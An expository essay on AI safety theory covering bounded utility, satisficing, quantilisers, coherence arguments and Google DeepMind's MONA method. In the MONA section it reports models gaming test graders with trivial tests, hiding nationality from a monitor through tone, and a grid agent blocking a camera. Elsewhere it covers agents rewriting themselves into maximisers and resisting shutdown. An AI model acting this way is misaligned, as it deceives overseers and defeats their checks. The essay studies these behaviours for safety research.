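Even without a penalty set by the designers, an agent has reason to avoid actions that put its paperclips at risk. At 0.99, it has at most 0.01 left to gain. Suppose it could make success certain by seizing a city's factories, but people would destroy its paperclips if the attempt failed. The attempt would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 99%. An agent that valued every extra paperclip equally would accept far worse odds, since a 1% chance of a trillion paperclips has an expected value of ten billion. An upper limit on utility therefore restrains a weak agent, but the restraint fades as the agent becomes more capable and less likely to fail.

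A deadline can also end the work. If utility depends on whether 100 paperclips exist at noon today, nothing the agent does after noon can change its utility. "As soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because an agent that may have failed to deliver the paperclips would still prefer to deliver them late than never, so it would still have a reason to check. The notes in *Superintelligence 12* add that when time horizons are short and goals take few resources to achieve, investing in infrastructure is less worthwhile than working on the goal directly. But a deadline doesn't rule out drastic action beforehand.

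Diminishing returns are a less reliable limit. If the value of n paperclips is n ÷ (n + 1), the total never reaches 1, but every paperclip adds something. The 101st adds about 0.0001 and the millionth about a trillionth, so an agent that loses nothing by making paperclips never stops. Now suppose the value is the natural logarithm of n, and the agent loses 0.01 for each paperclip it makes. The 100th paperclip adds 0.01005, which is just worth the loss, but the 101st adds only 0.00995, so the agent stops at 100 even though the logarithm has no upper limit.

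### Value without an upper limit

A truly unbounded value function produces stranger behaviour than endless work. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that turns one probability distribution over states of the world into another, given a value function and an amount of optimising power. With no power, the distribution stays the same. As power increases, the expected value must never fall, and it must approach the highest value that any state has. Probability must also concentrate on high-value states, so that the chance of exceeding any given value below the maximum approaches 1.

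This extra condition is not redundant when value is unbounded. Consider a process that, at power k, produces a state worth 4ᵏ with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, and a worthless state otherwise. Its expected value is 2ᵏ. At k = 10, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a state worth 1,048,576, so its expected value is 1,024. At k = 20, its expected value is over a million, but its chance of producing anything of value is less than one in a million. As the process becomes more powerful, its expected value rises without limit, while a worthless state becomes almost certain.

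Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should accept such gambles. Cross and colleagues cite Wilkinson's argument that a coherent system of values requires accepting them, and Bottomley and Williamson's rebuttal. There is also dispute about whether the axioms of rational choice allow unbounded utility.

An upper bound on value prevents an agent from chasing tiny chances of vast prizes. If no state is worth more than 1, the expected value can approach 1 only if nearly all the probability lies on states worth nearly 1. The bound doesn't make the agent safe, since the paper's theorems about catastrophic goals all concern bounded functions.

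### Satisficing

One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested asking an AI to be only 89 to 95% certain of its result. This keeps the goal but relaxes the demand for the best option, an idea older than the debate about AI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices carry out the calculations that economic theory assumed. He proposed that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine their options one at a time, and take the first with a satisfactory outcome. By 1956 he was calling this "satisficing".

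Simon's example is someone selling a house who will accept any offer of at least $15,000. Offers may arrive one by one, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller may therefore never face offers of $16,000 and $25,000 at once, which was Simon's reply to the objection that a simple division into acceptable and unacceptable offers ignores that $25,000 is plainly better.

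Satisficing also takes much less thought than maximising. In chess, for example, a player who satisfices needs to find only a "good" move rather than the "best" one. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ variations. In two test positions, he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100 variations by looking for a line that led to a clearly won position.

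The threshold may itself come from maximising. In an appendix, Simon showed that a seller who knows the odds maximises the expected price by setting each day's acceptance price at the amount they can expect if they don't sell that day, and taking the first offer that meets it. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must accept the third day's offer if they haven't already sold. That offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. Half the second day's offers qualify, at an average of $17,500, and the other half of the time the seller waits for an expected $15,000. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect $16,250, which is the right acceptance price for the first day.

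Simon thought that real sellers lack the information for this calculation. They start high and adjust as offers come in. More generally, people's standards rise when they find satisfactory options easily and fall when they don't. This makes human satisficing a doubtful model for a safe AI system, because a system that adjusted its standards in the same way would keep raising them as its growing abilities made satisfactory options easier to find.

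### Whether a satisficer would stay one

Writers on AI risk usually give a satisficer a fixed threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, the agent's goal is met once the expected number of paperclips reaches 9, so a 90% chance of having made ten is enough and the agent need not keep recounting them. But Armstrong pointed out that an agent able to modify itself could easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser never picks an option with a lower expected score, so it will do at least as well by the satisficer's own measure. If the other ways of reaching the threshold are complicated, this may be the simplest.

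A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case where it is the only route. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect

1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and could expect exactly 9. She therefore rewrites herself before the show begins.

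Other commenters noticed that Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole plan in advance, such as "refuse the first prize". Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that chooses plans this way would already act like a maximiser in many situations. But it does so only when its target requires it. With a target of 8.5, either plan would satisfy Sally.

The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. A satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, but it also has no reason to become one if staying as it is meets the target. Its behaviour then depends on how it chooses among satisfactory options, which the definition doesn't specify. Simon had met the same problem in chess. A player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without looking for another, and when there are several, no theory predicts which one the player will find first. The satisficer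 might also build a separate machine to do the work, and commenters pointed out that this machine could keep gathering resources after the satisficer had met its target.

A threshold on expected utility also allows peculiar gambles. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which passes a threshold of 9. One commenter proposed counting at most nine paperclips in each outcome before taking the average, which makes the gamble worth practically nothing. But as Armstrong replied to a similar proposal, an agent that maximises this capped average is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. It would have the same reasons as the paperclip counter to keep recounting.

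### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way of choosing among good options. Her "quantiliser", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random according to the original weights. When q = 1, it imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to maximising.

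The advantage is a limit on harm. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser discards 99% of the base distribution, and the probability of everything that remains goes up by a factor of 100. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was, so expected harm can increase at most 100-fold. In general it can increase at most by a factor of 1/q. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, then for the quantiliser the chance is at most

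1/0.01 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10,000.

This is the worst case, in which all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%. If they are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at one in a million. A maximiser, however, always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is disastrous.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very probably safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The essay also asks how anyone would estimate the harm in the base distribution or decide how much risk to accept. If the base harm is c and the acceptable harm is r, then q, the fraction of top-ranked actions the system picks from, should be at least c ÷ r. With c at one in a million and r at one in 100,000, q is 0.1. If c is ten times higher than the designers think, the limit on harm is also ten times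 higher than they intended.

*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behaviour as the base distribution. A teacher who writes a reward function may forget to penalise some kinds of failure, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures they forget should therefore be ones that people rarely commit, and a system that imitates people will rarely commit them either.

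Quantilisers also partly answer Armstrong. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't a good way to quantilise if that step is very unlikely under the base distribution. The protection therefore depends on whose behaviour the base distribution is drawn from. It would be weaker with AI developers, some of whom might well try to build a maximiser.

The limit weakens over a series of choices, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and a person would take each one time in a hundred and all three one time in a million. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses one step at a time will take all three every time if each is the highest-scoring option at the time. If it chooses the whole plan at once, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

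A language model could supply the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a natural way to do this, by sampling from a suitably conditioned model, but raises doubts about how much safety it adds. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. When it picks the best of 100 responses, the result can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, so the risk is at most 100 times that of a single response. The benefits are limited in the same way, since a brilliant idea that turns up once in a million draws will turn up, on average, at most once in 10,000 attempts of 100 draws each.

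### Limiting the horizon of training

Quantilisation limits how hard a system selects among its actions. A method from Google DeepMind limits how far ahead the selection looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for the rewards that come after it as well as for its own, so training can discover a plan whose early steps pay off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace

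immediate reward + expected future rewards

with

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", limits how far ahead a system optimises. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later on, without waiting to see what happens. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The method is meant to prevent specification gaming that takes several steps, even when nobody can detect it.

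In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. If thorough and trivial tests both scored 1, and the model's code then scored 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones, trivial tests would earn 2 in total and thorough ones 1.6. Ordinary training would therefore favour trivial tests. Training with MONA would favour neither, because it compares only the scores given to the tests themselves, which are equal.

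The results followed this pattern in all ten runs of each method. Models given ordinary training wrote trivial tests and scored well on them, but their code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models earned less of the measured reward and wrote better code. One awkward feature of the design is that the researchers first told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was already good at such problems and they wanted to give training something to improve. They think this affected what the models tried.

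In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor rarely penalised. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, whom it was supposed to accept, the model mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same finances, whom it was supposed to reject, it mentioned "very little disposable income".

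When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply, which confirmed that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA models were unaffected, and did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency influenced what the model learned in training.

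In the third experiment, the researchers varied the agent's horizon. A simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent received 1 for each box and lost 0.01 at every step, so the plan with the highest reward was to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. Noisy approval made the short-sighted agent less reliable at the task, but even with a lot of noise, an agent with some intermediate horizon did the task well without blocking the camera.

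The source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the result served as the approval for the first step. The model then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, because approval once again depended on the actual outcome.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so the programming model could still write code that just returns the expected answers to its tests. A model still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. The method also rules out valuable strategies along with harmful ones. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still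 monitor and correct, but they expected that much stronger ones might need it.

MONA makes the training algorithm short-sighted, but not necessarily the trained system. Just as a system rewarded for something need not have it as a goal, a system trained one step at a time may still have long-term aims, from pretraining or from a character that its developers gave it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might cheat over several steps even though this part of its training never encouraged it to. Their experiments show that short-horizon training removes one source of long plans, but they don't establish how far ahead the goals of a large language model would reach.

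### Caring about actions instead of outcomes

MONA evaluates an action partly on its own merits and not by its results. People apply many moral rules the same way. An honest person may refuse to lie even when one lie would prevent two lies by others. An agent that wanted as few lies in the world as possible would tell the lie, and might seek power over other people to stop them from lying, whereas an agent that only refuses to lie itself would not need that power.

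A utility function can score an agent's own actions as well as the state of the world, and the agent's behaviour depends on which of its actions are scored. An agent that wants to tell as few lies as possible over its whole existence might lie today to avoid having to lie twice tomorrow. It might also resist retraining that would make it less honest. An agent whose utility depends only on whether its present action is a lie has no such reason to do either.

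Rules of this kind can be combined with maximising. A trading agent could seek as much profit as possible while ranking every illegal trade below making no trade. It would never knowingly break the law, however large the profit, but it would still have reason to look for harmful trades that the law allows.

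## Whether rational choice requires maximising a utility function

Engineers can give a system a deadline, a threshold or rules about its own actions. According to one argument, such limits don't matter much, because any agent capable enough to avoid obvious mistakes will maximise the expected value of a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces this argument to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Yudkowsky later made it well known. It has four steps:

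1. Unless an agent's choices fit some utility function, the agent can fall into a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will avoid sure losses.
3. Its choices will therefore fit some utility function.
4. Agents of this kind tend to seek power and to resist being switched off.

Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument. They call an agent coherent if its preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.

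### What the axioms require

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. Their theorem has four conditions, or axioms, which apply to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. For the traveller who preferred Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, they amount to the following:

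- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the traveller prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Since Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, Cardiff beats Amsterdam.
- **Independence.** If Cardiff beats Bangkok, then a coin toss between Cardiff and some other place beats a coin toss between Bangkok and that same place. The same is true at any other odds.
- **Continuity.** A lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam beats a certain trip to Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is high enough, and loses to it if the chance is low enough.

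An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem is useful because it makes preferences easy to write down. Ten destinations form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers, one for each destination, are enough to determine the agent's preferences among all of them.

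The utilities need not be represented anywhere in the agent. A traveller who chooses by instinct and has never heard of utility can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms also leave open what the agent wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so a person who most wants to stay at home can satisfy them as well as one who most wants to rule the world.

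### A money pump

A separate set of arguments, known as money pumps, links the axioms to sure losses. Suppose a second traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and will pay £10 to swap any ticket for one they like better. They start with a ticket to Amsterdam. A travel agent offers to swap it for Bangkok, then Cardiff, then Amsterdam, charging £10 each time. The traveller accepts every swap and ends up with the original ticket and £30 less.

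Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy. The traveller could have refused every offer, which would have been better in one respect they care about and worse in none. If their preferences stay the same, the travel agent can repeat the cycle until the traveller runs out of money.

This pump works against violations of transitivity. To support the first step of the coherence argument, its defenders need a similar pump for each of the other axioms, and they already have trouble with continuity. A parent who will accept no risk to a child's life, however small, to gain a penny violates continuity. Such a parent would pay a penny to remove a risk of one in ten, one in a million or one in a trillion. This isn't a sure loss, because the penny buys some safety, though it may look extravagant. The best-known money pump for continuity leads to the same kind of payment.

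### Options that an agent cannot rank

Completeness is a greater difficulty for the argument. Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such strategies. Neither is a similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro overlooked completeness in his derivation.

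An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate completeness, because it may lack a preference between them without being indifferent. Thornley compares a choice between two pots of ten dollars with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to one pot settles the first choice, so the person was indifferent. Adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the second, in which case the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have a higher utility than the album.

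In *Economics without Preferences*, the economist Mandler denies that such gaps in preferences are irrational. A person may have several conflicting views about how to trade off two goods when the goods do not provide different amounts of the same benefit. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, adds that gaps can arise when someone regards several conflicting utility functions as reasonable.

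There is a money pump for such a person too. They own the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers them the album for both, and then offers the egg alone for the album. The person has no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

But their preferences don't require them to. Thornley proposes a policy: never choose an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the owner will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. They had no preference for the egg over the album, so refusing doesn't go against their preferences. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can plan ahead. The policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness.

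The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore escape them as well.

One commenter on Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* called its title plainly wrong and thought the case against completeness needed to be more compelling. Part of the dispute is about whether a "coherence theorem" must cover all four axioms or can be any result that connects avoiding some kind of loss with some kind of consistency. Another commenter suspected that Thornley's policy gradually completes an agent's preferences, since every option the agent turns down restricts what it may choose later.

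The most detailed reply is *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth had once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, but changed his mind. In its example, the two share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

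John and David could both do better by signing a contract in advance. Suppose that on 40 occasions they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and on 80 occasions they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. John agrees never to block the first swap, and David agrees to let a coin toss decide whether he blocks the second. Forty mushroom pizzas then become anchovy, and about 40 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. John and David eat anchovy about as often as before, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom about 40 times, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by a contract or by modifying itself, and that preferences are stable only if a utility function can represent them.

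The two gain from a contract only if neither looks beyond the next swap. If John knew that pepperoni would follow, he would accept anchovy without a contract, and the pair would reach pepperoni anyway. If he didn't know, he would not notice the loss and would have no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their agents are oddly inconsistent, since they plan ahead when signing contracts but not when trading. They suggest that the argument fits cases where the planning happens outside the agent, as when a designer or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent.

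That case may well be realistic for AI, but it shows only that training might produce complete preferences, not that a capable agent with incomplete ones would see its mistake and correct it. The contract also requires John and David to have similar beliefs about which offers are coming, and swaps that both can accept. A commenter imagined the pair on a desert island, waiting for a boat with room for only one of them, where neither would sign a contract that might leave him behind.

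The question matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. An agent with a preferential gap between being switched off now and being switched off later would have no reason to give anything up to change the date.

### Whether capable systems would avoid sure losses

Even if a money pump existed for every axiom, a capable system would not necessarily be immune to all of these pumps. Tarsney doubts Yudkowsky's claim that optimisation will eliminate agents open to sure losses, and cites critical work by Thornley and another philosopher, Adam Bales. One reason for doubt is that the danger is often hypothetical. To exploit the traveller with circular tastes, someone has to know about those tastes, want to profit from them and have the right tickets to sell. In practice, people who take advantage of others mostly use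 force, fraud, economic power or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against any of these.

Organisations under heavy competitive pressure also violate the axioms. Suppose a company board has three members who rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob, X, Y, Z; and Carol, Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so its preferences form a circle like the traveller's. Many companies nevertheless decide by majority vote, so either the risk of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

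Avoiding every possible sure loss also has drawbacks. Choosing exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, across every detailed state the world might be in, takes more computation than any real system has. Effort spent making a system's preferences consistent could instead go into making it better at its work. And a system with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. A successor that preferred X to Z, for example, would pay to replace Z with X, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse.

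A weaker version of the second step is still plausible. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, and a competent system would not keep losing money in foreseeable ways. So it is reasonable to expect capable systems to behave roughly like expected utility maximisers in the situations they meet most often, especially where people could profit from their mistakes.

### Whether being a maximiser predicts anything

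The fourth step, from maximising some utility function to seeking power, has a different weakness. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued at length for a complaint like the one Roko had raised against Yudkowsky ten years earlier. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sums up Shah's argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

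A robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator only twitches, but it perfectly maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. One such function gives 1 for each moment at which the robot makes the movement it actually makes, and 0 otherwise. If the robot breaks down on Tuesday, a function that ranks breaking down on Tuesday above everything else also fits its behaviour. The robot doesn't try to prevent the breakdown, gather resources or do anything else that would worry anyone.

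We can defend the traveller who lost £30 in the same way. If they wanted to hold a Bangkok ticket at one o'clock, a Cardiff ticket at two and an Amsterdam ticket at three, and thought £30 a fair price for this, they made no mistake. The research group AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above any other.

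A second argument supports Shah's conclusion. The arguments for AI risk don't seem to depend on chance, so they should also apply in a world where an AI system could predict everything with certainty. In that world, most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would be irrelevant, because they are about lotteries, and the only remaining requirement would be a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be strange if such a ranking were enough to make a system take over the world.

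One commenter on Shah's argument accepts it as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Some behaviour is much easier to describe by its utility function than move by move, and it tends to look goal-directed. Like Yudkowsky's comparison of Deep Blue with a tossed coin, this criterion separates a chess program from the twitching robot, whose utility function would have to list every twitch. But it adds a requirement, not found in the axioms, that the utility function be simple.

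Restricting what the utility function may depend on also gives the theory some content. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers a world without chance, in which only the state at a final moment has any value. Suppose that state consists of the traveller's ticket and bank balance. The traveller could finish with an Amsterdam ticket and £100, but goes round the circle and finishes with the same ticket and £70. If that was the best choice, £70 must be worth at least as much to them as £100. If they would also accept a gift of £30 afterwards, £100 must be worth at least as much as £70, so the two are worth the same to them. A traveller who prefers £100 therefore made a mistake by going round the circle. We also can't say that the twitching robot values its twitches for their own sake, because only the final state has value.

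But the restriction to final states is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it does not follow from the axioms of rational choice. Shah is therefore right that dangerous goals cannot be derived from rationality alone. He still thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he bases this expectation on facts about people and training.

### Pressure towards coherence

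In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts says the original argument began from the idea that whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximise their expected sum. Grace accepts that coherence permits any behaviour but denies that this makes it irrelevant, because the coherence arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit.

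The traveller shows how this could work. Many utility functions would fit their circular swaps, including one that values going round in circles. But someone who notices that they have lost £30 and still have the same ticket is unlikely to start valuing the swaps themselves. They will more probably drop one of the three preferences, for example by deciding that Amsterdam is not better than Cardiff. They then stop losing money on swaps and can spend it on getting to Cardiff. The change makes them more consistent and better at bringing about a particular result.

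It is uncertain how strong this pressure would be. Each of the three swaps was an improvement by the traveller's own standards, so it isn't obvious to them that anything went wrong. The pressure also doesn't determine which preference they will give up or how broad the remaining ones will be, since a traveller can become consistent about holidays without starting to care about the distant future.

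Selection from outside could have the same effect on agents that feel no such pressure themselves. In the discussion of Shah's argument, one commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market, who don't care about finishing with the most play money but enjoy making prices hit silly numbers such as 69 and 666. The market would then be full of easy profits that nobody took. Another commenter replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money and that anyone who did trade for profit would come to dominate. Both could be right, because the profits would remain only while nobody in the class wanted them, and one teenager who did would be enough to change the market.

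For AI systems, training is the corresponding form of selection. In his version of the argument, Yudkowsky assumes that grading systems on later results will penalise those that go round in circles or waste energy, and so select against the odd utility functions in Shah's examples. This is plausible wherever developers reward models for completing long tasks. However, it is a prediction about training, and grading results can also favour a makeshift set of habits that happen to achieve them.

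### Whether utility could be unbounded

Even an agent that satisfied all the axioms and cared only about results would not need an unbounded utility function. If every lottery has only a finite number of possible prizes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow utility functions with or without an upper limit. If the world can end up in only a finite number of ways, utility must have an upper limit, because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. Tarsney assumes a finite number of outcomes and puts all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

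When lotteries may have infinitely many prizes, the axioms rule out unbounded utility. The reason is an old puzzle called the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player gets a prize with a utility of 2ⁿ. The probability that it takes n tosses is 1 in 2ⁿ, so the expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. The game is possible only if there are prizes of every size, and so only if utility is unbounded.

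An agent that maximised expected utility would prefer a ticket for this game to any prize it could win. If it won a prize worth 1,024, it would hand back the prize and a pound for another game, because a new ticket is worth more. It would then be back where it started but a pound poorer, and it would do the same after the next game, whatever it won. An agent with unbounded utility is therefore also open to a money pump.

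It also violates continuity. The agent prefers the ticket to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam. The axiom requires that a small enough chance of the ticket, with Amsterdam otherwise, be worse than a certain trip to Cardiff. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the ticket gives the gamble infinite expected utility, so no chance is small enough. Savage's axioms similarly allow only bounded utility functions, as the mathematician Peter Fishburn proved.

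The theory of rational choice therefore doesn't support the third step of the five-step argument, that more score is always better without limit, if that step means that utility has no upper limit. The step could still be true in the sense that more resources always help a little, as they do for the paperclip counter, whose utility never exceeds 1. The axioms don't determine whether more resources always help, because that depends on what the agent values and what it gives up by acting.

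### Valuing actions, or only part of the world

Much of the worry about coherent agents is about one type, sometimes called a "WorldSUM" agent (short for world-state utility maximiser), which cares about the whole state of the world and nothing else. The axioms don't require an agent to be of this type. An agent that scores its own actions, or cares about only a small part of the world, can satisfy every axiom without seeking control of the rest of the world.

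A trading program designed only for profit can be used to build a competitive one that obeys the law. The second program gets a utility of 1 for copying the first whenever the first would make a legal trade, 1 for making no trade whenever the first would break the law, and 0 for anything else. It is an expected utility maximiser, and it trades exactly as well as the first program within the law. Nobody can exploit it by its own standards, because its utility depends only on following this rule. A utility function can also refer to the past, so an agent might value never having been the first to break an agreement.

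If agents of both types are possible and coherent, which type people build will depend partly on how easy each is to train. Results are often easier to grade than actions. A trading program's profits are known every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train one model to seek profit and then train a second to imitate it within the rules, which suggests that a rule-following model would cost at most roughly twice as much to train. That would be expensive for a large project, but not impossible. The method fails if the first model is so capable that it does harm before anyone can train the second.

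Competition may not push developers towards building maximisers, because most companies don't want an agent that might empty their accounts or break the law to reach a target, just as they don't want such an employee. For a task such as writing software, an agent that cares only about the quality of its code may do as well as one with wider ambitions. This could change if developers believed they were in a race to superintelligence, or if people gave AI systems broad authority to act across the whole economy. It also depends on how closely governments and the public watch developers.

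Confining an agent to a limited domain is harder than it looks, because even an agent whose only actions are legal chess moves can affect the world through the machine it runs on. One commenter gave the hypothetical example of a chess program that learns to direct its own search. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close some running programs. If the chess program searched very widely early in the game, it could trigger this and have more memory for the remaining moves. Training would reinforce the wide early search because it won more games, even though the program had no information about other software. A fixed limit on memory would prevent this.

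The hardest question is whether such restrictions would survive if AI systems began to redesign themselves or build their successors. A system that values following a rule has a reason to keep it, so the coherence argument doesn't establish that a system with a goal will treat its restrictions as obstacles and gradually remove them, as some people expect. A person may resent having to ask permission and look for a way round it, yet regard being kind to their partner as part of who they are. Nobody yet knows what would make an AI system regard a trained restriction as an obstacle or as part of what it values. Tests of behaviour can't settle which view a very capable system takes, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

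## How current models behave: persistence, cheating and inconsistency

A system's behaviour can't prove what its ultimate goal is, but it can be evidence against some possibilities. A maximiser with the wrong goal picks the highest-scoring option it can find, so it should go wrong in the same direction every time it meets the same problem. It should push a quantity up for as long as this raises its score, and stop as soon as it doesn't. Its goal should not depend on how someone words a request. It should cheat whenever it predicts that cheating will raise its score. A system of trained habits may do some of these things some of the time, but there is no general reason to expect it to do them reliably.

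### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same problems many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would produce mainly bias, whereas a "hot mess", which fails differently each time, would produce mainly variance. The paper's main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

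error incoherence = variance ÷ error.

It runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at writing a program, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a single test and 0 if it fails. If eight pass, the average is 0.8. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error is their sum, 0.2. The error incoherence is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8. A model that failed all ten attempts would have an error of 1, all of it bias, and an error incoherence of 0.

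For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses a version of this formula for probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in half its attempts and 0.1 in the other half, so its average answer is an even split. In natural logarithms, the error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so the error incoherence is about 0.42.

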